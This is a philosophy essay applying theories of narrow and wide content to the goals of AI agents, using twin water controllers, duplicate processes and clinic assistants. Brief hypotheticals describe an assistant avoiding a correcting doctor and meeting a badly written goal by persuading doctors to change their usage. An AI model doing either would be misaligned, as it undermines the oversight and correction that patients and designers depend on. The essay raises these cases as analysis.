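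If "water" has one sense and the two factors count equally, a litre of XYZ gets half marks for its appearance and a litre of steam gets half marks for its chemistry. The scores are again 5, 4 and 6, and the agent makes the same choice. But it has no reason to ask what the speaker meant, because the word has only one sense. It would also exchange the 6 litres of H2O for 13 litres of XYZ, whoever the water was for. That would suit a farmer but be useless to a chemist who needed H2O. If the weights depend on the setting, this agent also has a reason to ask, and the two theories give designers much the same advice.

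The calculation for the one-sense agent assumes that something that is half water is worth half as much as water. None of these experiments tested that assumption. Someone could regard XYZ as a borderline case of water and still be perfectly happy to drink it.

Tobia and colleagues leave open whether the setting fixes what "water" means on a given occasion or only brings one of its meanings to mind. If it only brings a meaning to mind, an agent that relies on the setting can misinterpret the word. For example, it might assume that an order for water in a chemistry department is for a lab when the order came from the canteen.

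### Do survey answers show what a word refers to?

Many philosophers think that surveys of this kind are poor evidence about reference. Martí objects in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that the answers are only people's initial responses to a story. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), Devitt and Porter argue that researchers should test theories of reference against how people use words, not against their opinions about cases, and that people who give contradictory answers may lack competence with the word. Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is hard to say what kind of variation among speakers would count against externalism.

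Some participants appear to misread the questions. Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, asked people whether a statement made on Twin Earth in the eighteenth century was true when it was made. In pilot studies, some participants seemed to count the statement as true if the speaker believed it. Others seemed to judge whether it would be true on Earth today. The researchers therefore taught these distinctions before the main experiments, each of which had 200 participants who passed every attention check.

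One study examined what happens when travellers from Earth go on applying "water" or "salt" to a different substance. Participants tended to say that the word's reference changes over time, even though nobody intends to change it. So if the Earth agent's owners moved to Twin Earth and stayed, "water" in their orders might come to cover XYZ, while an agent that kept to the acquisition reading would go on looking for H2O. The study also found that judgements like Putnam's were more common than earlier surveys had suggested, which gives some support to the complaint that those surveys were confusing.

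Defenders of surveys reply that philosophers made claims about ordinary judgement first. Tobia and colleagues quote several who call Putnam's verdict "our intuition" or say that most people share it. One writes of people who don't share it that "it is hard to know what to do with such people". If a theory rests on a claim about what most people think, a survey can show that the claim is false. A critic might still say that ordinary speakers defer to experts about "water", as they do about "ribosome". Tobia and colleagues answer that their graduate students responded to the setting as the online participants did. That is weak evidence about deference, because the students came mostly from economics, political science, neuroscience and sociology, and the question was about salmon. The Italian chemists are a better test. They were stricter than laypeople about what is wholly water, but not about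 what is a type of water.

Devitt and Porter reasonably advise looking at usage, but usage is messy too. When Mazzuca and colleagues asked 17 Italians to name types of water in a guessing game, four named white spirit, a paint thinner, because its Italian name, "acquaragia", contains the word for water. Designers can't avoid this problem by leaving questions about reference to philosophers. An agent that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes, and if the critics are right about surveys, it learns more mistakes than its designers realise.

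Language models learn "water" from far more usage than any survey collects, and researchers have begun to compare them with people on word meaning. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) compares the two models' answers with human judgements from an earlier study, though not for "water". Even if a model answered every Twin Earth question as people do, its answers would not settle what its word refers to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen follow Putnam in arguing that a word's natural history largely determines its reference. If so, a model's word could refer to H2O even if the model called XYZ water. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag denies that this argument shows that a model's words refer to anything.

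## Theories of narrow content, applied to the two water agents

If Putnam's argument carries over to machines, the Earth agent aims to store H2O and the Twin agent aims to store XYZ. An engineer can still use one explanation to predict which valve either agent will open. The philosopher Ned Block makes the same point about people in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He imagines that he and his twin on Twin Earth are each standing by a swimming pool with their trousers on fire, thinking that what they call "water" puts out fires. Block accepts that they are thinking about different liquids, but both jump in, and he believes that something common to their thoughts helps to explain why.

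Philosophers have given at least five accounts of what twins have in common. Most of these philosophers wrote about belief, but their accounts also work for goals, and Jackson explicitly intends his to. A useful test for each account is the case where a ship carries the Earth agent to Twin Earth, and the agent can store either 10 litres of XYZ from a lake or 6 litres of H2O that came on the ship.

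### A shared description

The simplest proposal is that the two agents share a description of what they want. Their common goal might be that *my tank contain the kind of stuff that, around here, is the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes*. H2O fits the description on Earth and XYZ fits it on Twin Earth, so the same description gives the agents different wide goals. The words "around here" are needed because the rest of the description fits both liquids.

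The list of water's jobs in the description only picks out a kind. The agent wants that kind in any form, including steam, so its goal isn't a role goal.

On the ship, what the agent should store depends on how we read "here". On the local reading, it should store the 10 litres from the lake, and on the acquisition reading, the 6 litres of H2O. We can't tell which description is right by comparing the two duplicates, because the same description applies to both. We would have to find out what the agent would do if it learned that it had moved, and a controller with no record of its own past may have no settled disposition either way.

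The main problem is that words in the description, such as "clear" and "liquid", may have wide contents themselves. A third planet could have lakes of a transparent powder so fine that it flows and produces exactly the readings that water does. An agent trained there could be another duplicate of the Earth agent, yet it would never have encountered a liquid. We could replace "liquid" with a description of how liquids behave, but the words in that description might be wide too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that ordinary language has enough narrow words to replace all the wide ones.

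One reply is to keep replacing words in the description of the goal until it mentions only the agent's own inputs and very general notions. Chalmers argues that Putnam's reasoning doesn't extend to words such as "cause", "part", "two" and "and", at least when speakers aren't relying on other people's usage. So the goal that all the duplicates share might be that *my tank contain the kind of stuff that usually caused readings like these while I was training*. This goal is still about the world, because only the right stuff in the tank satisfies it, whatever the instruments show. But it has odd consequences. For example, if the readings in training were usually caused by hot air producing mirages, the agent's goal would be to fill its tank with hot air.

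A less drastic reply is that narrowness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method of subtraction, in which we start with every true description of what the Earth agent wants and remove those that are false of some duplicate. A duplicate surrounded by XYZ is enough to remove "it wants H2O", but we need one surrounded by powder to remove "it wants a clear liquid". The further we have to go from the actual world to find a duplicate that lacks a content, the narrower that content is. "The clear liquid around here" is narrow enough for engineers whose agents will never operate where the lakes contain powder.

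### A role in the agent's reasoning

Block identifies narrow content with conceptual role, not with a description that both twins would accept. A symbol's conceptual role is the part it plays in the reasoning and decisions that connect a thinker's inputs to its outputs. The symbol's other causes and effects don't count. Logical words are the clearest examples. If a system tends to infer P\*Q from P and Q, and to infer each of P and Q from P\*Q, it is reasonable to say that the asterisk means "and" in that system. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, extends the idea to symbols inside a computer, and includes in a symbol's role what it would do as well as what it does.

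Suppose the Earth agent has an internal symbol, W, that works like this:

- If the camera shows clear liquid in the tank and the gauge reads *n*, the agent records that the tank holds *n* litres of W.
- If the record shows less W than the target, the agent opens the inlet.
- If a liquid boils at an unfamiliar temperature, the agent stops recording it as W.

The two agents then share the goal of having the tank full of W, where W is whatever symbol plays this role in the machine. The Twin agent has a symbol with exactly the same role.

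The role is enough to predict what the Earth agent will do after the voyage. It will pump in the 10 litres from the lake, unless it boils a sample and finds that XYZ boils at a different temperature. But the three rules don't determine whether a tank of XYZ that the agent never tests is a success or a mistake.

For this reason critics doubt that conceptual role is a kind of content. Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that what remains of a content without its relation to the world must still be content. Fred Dretske said of a similar theory that nobody gets ice cream by turning the crank faster if they never put any cream in. Block replies that meaning has two components, a conceptual role inside the head and a relation between symbols and the things they stand for, and that the second supplies what Dretske says is missing. He doesn't mind if people call the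 role a determinant of content instead of a kind of content, since he thinks the issue is verbal. But the distinction matters for our question. If the content of a goal is the set of conditions that would satisfy it, then Block has given the two agents a common mechanism but not yet a common goal.

Gilbert Harman tries to use only one component by letting roles extend beyond the skin to the things a thinker perceives and acts on. The two agents would then have different roles because they handle different liquids. The account needs an addition to handle travellers. According to Putnam, someone from Earth who splashes down in XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water" is wrong, but her word is now connected to XYZ. Harman answers that the liquid she normally refers to is the one that matters. Block suspects that this is really a theory of reference. Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics,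 and Syntactic Semantics* argues instead that a narrow conceptual-role theory is the right one for explaining, from the inside, how a cognitive agent understands language.

The other standard objection is holism. Block's theory has no sharp line between inferences that define a word and inferences that merely use it, so any difference in reasoning may be a difference in meaning. If you would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and your neighbour wouldn't, it is unclear whether you mean the same thing by "tiger", and the same is true if you disagree about inferring "animal". Now suppose the Earth agent learns that W expands when it freezes, and starts leaving room in the tank in cold weather. The role of W has changed, so if the role is the goal, the goal has changed too. A tool that alerted engineers to every change of goal would then alert them constantly.

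Block suggests replacing the question of whether two meanings are the same with a scale of similarity, as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Another option, which Block (1996) calls molecularism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, is to count only a small part of the role, one that many different thinkers could share. Engineers could stipulate, for instance, that only the link between recorded W and the inlet matters. That would be sensible, but it would be a definition they had chosen. With a similarity scale, they would still have to choose how far a role can drift before it amounts to a different goal. They would also have to decide whether faults count, such as whether opening the inlet whenever the lens fogs up is part of the role of W. Block asks the same question about people who commit the gambler's fallacy, and declines to answer it.

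### A function from training environments to goals

Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987) approached narrow content by asking what it is supposed to do. Together with a thinker's environment, it should yield a wide content. So they took it to be a function that does exactly that. For the two water agents, with *c* as the context of acquisition, the function is:

*f*(*c*) = that the tank contain the kind of liquid that filled the lakes in *c*

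This gives H2O when *c* is Earth and XYZ when *c* is Twin Earth. The agents share *f* and differ in *c*.

White's own version has two stages, which is helpful for machines because a goal like "this tank contains water" depends on two places. The environment where the agent acquired its concept of water determines the liquid, and the environment where it is operating now determines the tank:

*F*(*a*)(*o*) = that the tank at *o* contain the kind of liquid that filled the lakes in *a*

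After the voyage, the Earth agent's goal is *F*(Earth)(Twin Earth), which is that the tank it now controls on Twin Earth contain H2O. It should therefore store the 6 litres from the ship.

Fodor noted that narrow content of this sort seems impossible to express, because any English sentence we might use has a wide content. The formula above describes *f* without expressing it, just as "the third word on the page" describes a word without saying it. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested expressing narrow content by putting brackets around ordinary sentences. The narrow content [the tank contains water] would belong to every state with that wide content, and to every internal duplicate of such a state.

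The brackets group too much together. Suppose a third controller, the textbook agent, learned chemistry and accepts a liquid only if its formula is H2O. It has the same wide goal as the Earth agent, so the brackets give it the same narrow content. But a duplicate of the textbook agent on Twin Earth would also look for H2O, and would reject the liquid in every lake there, so the Earth agent and the textbook agent have different functions. A description of the function is probably enough for engineering purposes anyway, since engineers need to work out its value for a given training environment.

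A harder problem is that *f* has no satisfaction conditions. If both tanks are full of XYZ, the Twin agent has met its goal and the Earth agent hasn't, so there is no answer to whether *f* itself is met. It is also unclear which functions count as contents. Nothing in the definition rules out a function that yields H2O for Earth and custard for every other planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we care only about functions that a mind could compute, and so perhaps about the procedure that computes them. That brings the view close to that of Block, who claims that conceptual role determines such a function. Fodor, whose main argument for narrow content had been about causal powers, later gave up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

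### The diagonal

Stalnaker's work on a different problem suggests a way to give *f* satisfaction conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with a belief about a beaker, but it works equally well for the goal "the tank contains water." Each row of the table describes one of three contexts the agent might be in and shows which tanks would satisfy the goal it has in that context. The source is the liquid that filled the lakes in the agent's training environment, and the tank is the one it controls now.

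| Context | Tank of XYZ, as in context 1 | Tank of H2O, as in context 2 | Tank of sulphuric acid, as in context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. XYZ source, XYZ tank | **Yes** | No | No |
| 2. H2O source, H2O tank | No | **Yes** | No |
| 3. H2O source, acid tank | No | Yes | **No** |

Each row is a wide content. In context 1 the agent's goal is that the tank contain XYZ, and in contexts 2 and 3 it is that the tank contain H2O. The diagonal, in bold, pairs each context with the tank the agent has there. Its entries are yes, yes, no, a pattern that no row has. The diagonal is the goal *that my tank contain the same kind of liquid as the source of my concept of water*.

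The Earth agent knows no chemistry, so it can't tell context 1 from context 2 and doesn't know which row represents its goal. But it can know that it has succeeded if it is in either of those contexts, and that it has failed if it is in context 3. The diagonal also shows that the agent only needs to know whether two samples match, not what they are made of.

The ship adds a context that isn't in the table, with an H2O source and an XYZ tank, and the diagonal goal is not satisfied there. So the agent should store the 6 litres if it knows that the lake is different. If it only suspects a difference, it should take the 10 litres as long as it thinks the chance of a match is above 60 per cent, because the lake's expected score is then above 6.

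Stalnaker himself is sceptical about narrow content, and it isn't clear that anyone has proposed the diagonal as a complete theory of it. One drawback is that we have to know the wide contents before we can fill in the rows, so the diagonal can't explain why the agents have the wide goals they do. It also covers only contexts in which the agent has the goal. Suppose a safety system has the goal that no machine in the plant have any goals. A plant where no machine has goals ought to satisfy it, but the diagonal has no entry for that plant, because nothing there has the safety system's goal.

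Block and Stalnaker raised the most serious difficulty in a 1999 paper. To draw up the list of contexts, we have to decide what to hold constant from one to the next. If we hold constant only the symbol W, the list includes a machine in which W stands for diesel, and the goal is satisfied when that machine has a tank of diesel, even in a world with nothing like water. If we hold constant what W refers to, a tank of XYZ on Twin Earth no longer counts as a success, and the diagonal is just the Earth agent's wide goal again. Holding constant the narrow content of W would be circular, because we need the list to work out what that content is.

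Another option, easier to apply to machines than to people, is to hold constant the controller's whole internal state, including its weights and memory. That includes the Twin agent and probably excludes the diesel machine, whose other settings would be different. It isn't quite enough, because what a system does next can depend on more than its state at one moment. Justin Fisher imagined creatures called pulselings, whose brains work properly only because cosmic rays hit them a hundred times a second. For an instant, a pulseling driving down a road could have the same brain state as a saxophone-playing creature from a planet without the rays. Similarly, two controllers could hold identical bits at one instant and then do different things if an outside signal drives one of them. Chalmers's solution is to also hold constant the system's dispositions to move from one internal state to another.

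This gives a definite list of contexts but a goal with rather little content. The list would include a duplicate controller plugged into a video game, whose "source" and "tank" are numbers in the game's memory. The shared goal would be something like *that whatever is at the end of this cable match whatever was there before*. If the agent's memory has to match exactly, the agent has a new goal every time it records a gauge reading, which is the problem of holism again. Designers can ignore some changes, but they can't use the diagonal to decide which ones. Block and Stalnaker's objection seems right as far as it goes, because the diagonal is a good way to state a shared goal that we have already identified but a poor way to discover one.

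### Sets of centred worlds

In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker says that philosophers apply the same two-dimensional apparatus to examples in the same way, then disagree about what the results mean. Lewis and Chalmers interpret the apparatus differently from the diagonal account. In their view, a state's narrow content is the set of ways the world could be, from the thinker's point of view, that fit the state, whether or not the state exists in those worlds. Chalmers's *The Components of Content* credits Lewis, Stalnaker, and David Kaplan's work on language.

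For the two water agents, the shared goal is roughly this set:

{⟨*w*, *x*, *t*⟩ : in world *w* at time *t*, the tank next to *x* contains the kind of clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes *x* is used to}

Each member is a centred world, with *x* as the marked individual and *t* as the marked time. The marked individual is needed because, as Jackson points out, the set of worlds containing beards captures the belief that there are beards but not the belief that *I* have one. Similarly, the set of worlds containing a full tank captures only the goal that some tank be full, which a full tank in another town would satisfy.

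To decide whether a centred world belongs in the set, we suppose that things actually are that way. If the liquid in our lakes turned out to have been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ and that a tank of XYZ is a tank of water. So the set includes the Twin agent's situation when its tank is full of XYZ. A separate question is whether XYZ would have been water if our lakes, which in fact contain H2O, had contained XYZ instead. Putnam answers no, which gives us the wide content. Chalmers keeps both answers, as two dimensions of content.

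The two dimensions also distinguish the Earth agent from the textbook agent, which the brackets couldn't do. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, notes that on Kripke's analysis "water" and "H2O" pick out the same thing in every possible world, even though it took an empirical discovery to learn that water is H2O. So the two agents have the same goal on the wide dimension, but their goals differ on the narrow dimension because a centred world with XYZ in the lakes and the tank satisfies the Earth agent's goal but not the textbook agent's.

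By the formula above, the Earth agent on the ship should store the 6 litres of H2O, because it is used to lakes of H2O. But the formula is only an attempt to describe the set. What the agent should store depends on how it would classify the two liquids if it had a full account of where it was and how it got there. If it would then count the lake as water, its goal is local after all.

It is hard to see how a water controller could consider such an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question about animals, which presumably have thoughts but can't reflect on hypothetical scenarios. Daniel Dennett's method avoids the difficulty by identifying a creature's narrow content with the environments to which it is ideally suited, where its attempts to get what it wants always succeed. One problem is that a baby who pulls its hand away from hot things is well suited to worlds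 where heat causes injury, but needn't believe that heat causes injury. The method has a more basic problem with goals, because we can't pick out the environments where an agent always gets what it wants unless we already know what it wants.

An engineer could instead give the agent better instruments, teach it chemistry and see what it stores. But that would change the agent, so it might not show what the goal was before. A language model could answer questions about the scenarios, though its answers might not match what it would do. There may be no fact about how a simple controller would classify some centred worlds, in which case its goal is partly indeterminate. That doesn't seem a serious defect in the theory, since human desires are also partly indeterminate.

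Critics also doubt that we can describe the scenarios without words like "water", whose reference depends on the surroundings. The same objection applies to descriptions, but it has less force here. Chalmers explains in his review of the book *Narrow Content* that a function from centred worlds to things works somewhat like the description "the clear, drinkable liquid in my environment" but draws finer distinctions. The content can therefore be narrow even if our words for describing it aren't. Block and Stalnaker's question remains, because we still need to know which of the agent's states we are evaluating. They raised it in a wider dispute about whether reductive explanation requires conceptual analysis, which Chalmers and Jackson (2001) continue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*.

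### Two identical thoughts in one thinker

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in *Narrow Content* (2018) that no account of this kind can do what its defenders want. Their *Précis of narrow content* (2020) considers ways of assigning contents to individual thoughts. An assignment is narrow if it never gives different contents to two thoughts that are alike internally and in their relations to the rest of the thinker's inner life. Narrow assignments exist, since we could give every thought the same content, but the question is whether any of them are useful. One requirement for usefulness is that a thought's content, together with its circumstances, determines whether the thought is true.

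Whether a thought with a given narrow content is true can depend on the world, the agent and the time, which together make up a centred world. The agent matters because the Earth agent and the Twin agent could exist in the same universe, each representing that its own tank is full, when only one tank is. Their states would have the same narrow content but differ in truth. The time matters because Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly for ever, can have identical thoughts at different times that differ in truth.

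The Mirror Man case shows that a thought's narrow content doesn't always determine its truth value, even relative to a centred world. The two halves of Mirror Man's brain are mirror images, and each is thinking "Kit is human". The thought in one half is true because it is about a person to his left, while the thought in the other is false because it is about a wax replica to his right. But the two thoughts are alike in every internal respect and belong to the same thinker at the same time, so a narrow assignment that evaluates them at centred worlds has to give them the same truth value.

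The argument applies directly to the diagonal and to Lewis's sets of centred worlds. It also applies to *f* if contexts are centred worlds, because *f* would then have to give the two thoughts the same subject. It has less force against Block, who never claimed that conceptual role settles whether a thought is true. The argument doesn't depend on natural kinds, so Mirror Man would be a problem even if every lake in the universe held H2O.

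We could avoid the contradiction by specifying the thought itself as part of the circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that this works but think it makes things too easy, because we could then give every thought the same content and attribute every difference in truth to which thought it is.

Chalmers agrees that the argument defeats Lewis's version. He had already drawn the same lesson from David Austin's case, in which someone sees what look like two identical red dots and thinks "that is red" about each, when only one is red. But he denies that this helps externalism. Suppose a symmetrical thinker lives in a symmetrical galaxy, and someone outside the galaxy is watching one of two identical Kits. The thoughts "this Kit is being observed" and "that Kit is being observed" are alike in everything within the galaxy, yet one is true and the other false. By the same reasoning, the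 contents of thoughts would never depend only on what is in the thinker's galaxy. That would be strange, since referring to a person in front of you doesn't involve anything so far away. Chalmers concludes that content can depend on *which* particular things are involved as well as on what they are like, and that these can be things inside the head, such as the thinker's own experiences.

On Chalmers's view, exact duplicates don't share every content, because each has its own experiences. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the label excludes little. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, side with Chalmers, arguing that the real disagreement between internalists and externalists is over whether content depends on the environment. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways to interpret the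 Mirror Man case and argues that none of them refutes internalism. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the book's central argument a formidable obstacle for future internalists. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, objects to the book's framework but thinks a more traditional one would strengthen the case against internalism.

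Chalmers's reply seems to me the best of these. The Mirror Man case shows that centred worlds leave something out, but not that what they leave out is in the environment.

### Several identical processes

Identical processes are easier to produce than perfectly symmetrical brains. Suppose a water company runs the Earth agent's program as two processes on one computer, one for each of two tanks. Both processes load the same weights, start at the same moment and receive the same readings at every step. Each has the goal "this tank contains water". The north tank contains H2O and the south tank, unknown to anyone, contains XYZ. One goal is satisfied and the other isn't, although the world, the computer and the time are the same. If the computer counts as a single agent, it is in Mirror Man's situation.

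The easiest response is that each process is an agent in its own right, with its own centred world. Anandi Hattiangadi says something similar about the two halves of Mirror Man's brain. This response is more convincing for processes, which may share no memory and could run on separate computers without behaving differently. It is less convincing if both processes feed a single planner that manages the whole plant, since we might then want to attribute one set of goals to the whole system. It also doesn't cover some of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's other examples.

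In practice, the two processes would probably differ internally. Operating systems give each process its own number, and a program that controls the south tank usually has to store that its valve is on port 2. A narrow assignment can then give the processes different contents, such as "the tank on port 2 contains water", and the critique doesn't apply. It still applies if a switch outside the processes routes each one's commands to the right valve, because then nothing inside either process indicates which tank it controls.

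For that case we can use Chalmers's kind of solution and make the process itself part of the content. One goal is then *that the tank connected to this process contain water*, and the other is the same except that it concerns the other process. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne raise a difficulty for solutions of this kind. We should be able to know without research that the thought "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" is true. But if the content of each occurrence of the name involves that very occurrence, the two occurrences might refer to different people. Chalmers suggests that both are instances of a single mental symbol, and that the content involves the symbol and not its separate occurrences. Programmers already distinguish reading one variable twice from reading two variables that happen to hold the same value, so his suggestion is easier to apply to a program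 than to a brain, where it is much less clear what would count as the same symbol.

So the critique affects programs like this one only when we treat several processes as one agent and nothing inside them distinguishes one from another. In that case, a monitoring tool that identified goals purely by internal state would list one goal for the two processes and would have to report it as both satisfied and unsatisfied. Recording the process number next to each goal removes the contradiction, and the tool can do that without knowing what is in either tank.

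## Goals stated in a community's words

So far the duplicates have differed in the substances around them. Burge's most famous example, from *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), keeps the substances the same and changes only what other people mean by a word. This example applies to more of an AI system's goals than the XYZ case does, because people usually tell the system what to do in words, and most of those words don't name liquids.

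### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's argument has three steps. In the first, a man has had arthritis for years and has mostly true beliefs about it, such as that it is painful and that he has it in his wrists. But he doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints, so when his thigh starts to ache, he concludes that the arthritis has spread there. His doctor tells him that nobody can have arthritis in the thigh, and he accepts that he was wrong.

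Next, Burge imagines the same man in a community where doctors apply "arthritis" to rheumatoid ailments in general, including those of the thigh. Until he sees the doctor, his body, experiences and inner speech are the same as in the first case.

Nobody in that community has ever used "arthritis" for a disease of the joints alone, so he has had no chance to pick up that concept. He believes instead that he has a rheumatoid ailment in his thigh. Philosophers often call this wider category "tharthritis". A change in other people's usage alone has turned a false belief about arthritis into a possibly true belief about tharthritis.

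Putnam's argument depends on a fact about the natural environment that nobody knew in 1750, while Burge's depends on the social environment, where any doctor could tell the man the fact he is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reliance on experts "semantic deference". Putnam had noticed that a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart. Burge thinks we defer to experts about the disease as well as the word, so the community helps determine the content of our thoughts.

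The argument also applies to things with no hidden nature, such as the sofas and contracts in Burge's examples. Suppose someone believes that a contract has to be in writing, but the courts in his country enforce spoken ones. His belief is false, while his duplicate in a country whose lawyers use "contract" only for written agreements has a true belief. Much of what people ask office software to do involves words like this, such as "overdue" and "customer".

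Segal replies that Burge's patient never had the concept of arthritis. He argues that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so someone who thinks it can occur in a thigh must have a different concept, which he wrongly associates with the word. On this view the man believes the same thing in both communities, and English merely lacks a convenient word for his concept. Kent Bach also denies that Burge's examples show that any content is wide.

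This reply explains the man's behaviour before the appointment rather well, since he seeks treatment for his thigh just as he would for his wrist. It has more trouble explaining what he says afterwards. If he had been thinking of tharthritis all along, his belief was true and the doctor only taught him what the word "arthritis" means. He should then say that he still has the condition he meant, but he says that he was wrong about his thigh. Nearly everyone also has some false belief about arthritis, and if every misconception produced a new concept, the man and his doctor might not agree even when both say that he has arthritis in his wrists. Segal could limit the reply to mistakes about the definition, but he would then need a way to separate definitions from other beliefs, which Block's theory of conceptual role also lacked.

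Burge's argument relies on the man's willingness to accept correction. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that if people ignored experts, the argument would fail and an internalist theory would fit their language. Whether the argument applies to a machine may therefore depend on how the machine responds to correction.

### Two clinic assistants

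Suppose engineers in our community build a clinic assistant and tell it to reduce arthritis. It learned the word from medical records where every patient labeled "arthritis" had an inflamed joint. Engineers in the other community do the same. Doctors there also use the word for ailments in the thigh, but by chance none of those records reached the training set, so the two assistants learned from identical records and are duplicates.

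Each clinic has 100 patients. Sixty have inflamed joints, 30 have a rheumatoid ailment of the thigh and 10 have pulled muscles. Both assistants treat the joints and ignore the pulled muscles. The training records don't determine what they should do about the thigh ailments.

| What both assistants do about thighs | Our community, where 60 patients have "arthritis" | The other community, where 90 do |
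|---|---|---|
| Treat them | Treats 90, including 30 by mistake | Treats 90, with no mistakes |
| Leave them | Treats 60, with no mistakes | Treats 60 and misses 30 |
| Ask a local doctor first | Treats 60, with no mistakes | Treats 90, with no mistakes |

If Burge is right, exactly one assistant makes a mistake in each of the first two rows, although both do the same thing. In the third row neither makes a mistake, because the doctors give different answers and the assistants behave differently.

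In our community, treating thigh cases needn't set back the assistant's goal if it has time for everyone. But suppose it can treat only 60 patients and takes those it thinks have arthritis in order of arrival. It would probably treat about 40 joint cases and 20 thigh cases, leaving a third of the real arthritis cases untreated. Its duplicate, with the same limit, would treat 60 cases of what its own community calls arthritis.

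If Segal is right and both assistants treat thighs, both have the goal of reducing tharthritis, and neither makes a mistake. Our engineers made the mistake, because they built a machine with a different goal from the one they meant. The patients get the same treatment on either account, but the accounts differ about what a correction does. For Burge, the doctor who says "not thighs" tells the assistant how to achieve the goal it already has, while for Segal she replaces that goal with another. An assistant that understood its goals in Segal's way would have a reason to avoid her, since, judged by its current goal, she will make it neglect 30 patients. Designers should want Burge's description to be true of their system, and if Cappelen and Dever are right, building a system that accepts correction is part of making it true.

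Cappelen and Dever also distinguish two kinds of deference. They imagine people borrowing a category from an AI system that they don't understand, and using a new word for it. In semantic deference, the act of deferring is part of the word's meaning, so the word means "has the feature that makes the system's red light flash". In metasemantic deference, the act only helps to fix the meaning, so if the light tracks some property, the word means that property.

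With semantic deference, the AI clinic assistant's goal is to reduce *whatever the doctors here call arthritis*. It could achieve that without treating anyone, by persuading the doctors to stop using the word. With metasemantic deference, the doctors' usage determines that the goal concerns inflamed joints, and persuading them to call the condition something else would not reduce the number of inflamed joints. The first goal is simpler to write down, so an engineer could easily build it by accident.

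### What a language model's words refer to

Many assistants now run on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from a very large body of text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things because of where its training text came from, even if it was trained only on text. Its word "arthritis" could then refer to arthritis even though the model has had no contact with a wrist.

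Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. If Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would refer to no one. A model trained on the sentence Luke read has received words with the same history as Luke's, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

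They don't claim to have proved it. For them the central question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they find the usual reasons for denying this unconvincing. One is that a speaker must intend to refer. They answer that small children refer without thinking about reference, so if reference requires an intention, it can only be an implicit one to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a model can have even that intention.

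On this account, the clinic assistants' words can differ in reference even if they learned from identically worded texts. More commonly, a single model is trained on text from both communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate, and they add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. The reference of an instruction can be clearer than that of the model's own words, because the doctor who writes "reduce arthritis" belongs to only one of the communities.

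Ostertag denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference, drawing on work about contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing is the case instead of another. The liquid in our lakes may explain why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ without explaining why the word refers to anything at all. This is a real gap in the argument, but it matters less if we already grant that a system's words refer and are asking only what they refer to.

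In an internalist reply, Baggio and Murphy object that the argument fits names and natural kinds but not words such as "democracy". Burge's examples of sofas and contracts partly answer this objection, because deference can fix what a word refers to even when the thing has no hidden nature. But deference requires experts, and it is unclear who the experts on democracy are.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires intentions. They quote Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed the name's reference, because he doesn't intend to use it as others do. They also think that speakers need more specific intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on which concept led her to say it.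 They argue that a model has no such concept to settle the meaning, because it encodes the letters "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector that a model looks up at the start, but later layers of the network mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" in a passage about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a cricket report. The argument is stronger for a sentence with no context to show which kind of bat is meant.

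Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a Twin Earth case for models. Suppose the community that wrote the training text spoke English\*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, the model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They use the case to argue against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's claim that models respond to whether text is intelligible. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the case, since externalism predicts that models with identical weights can refer to different things. It is harder to believe that people who meant wildly different things would write the same sentences about the same world. The arthritis case avoids that problem because it needs only a small difference in meaning that the training text happened not to reveal.

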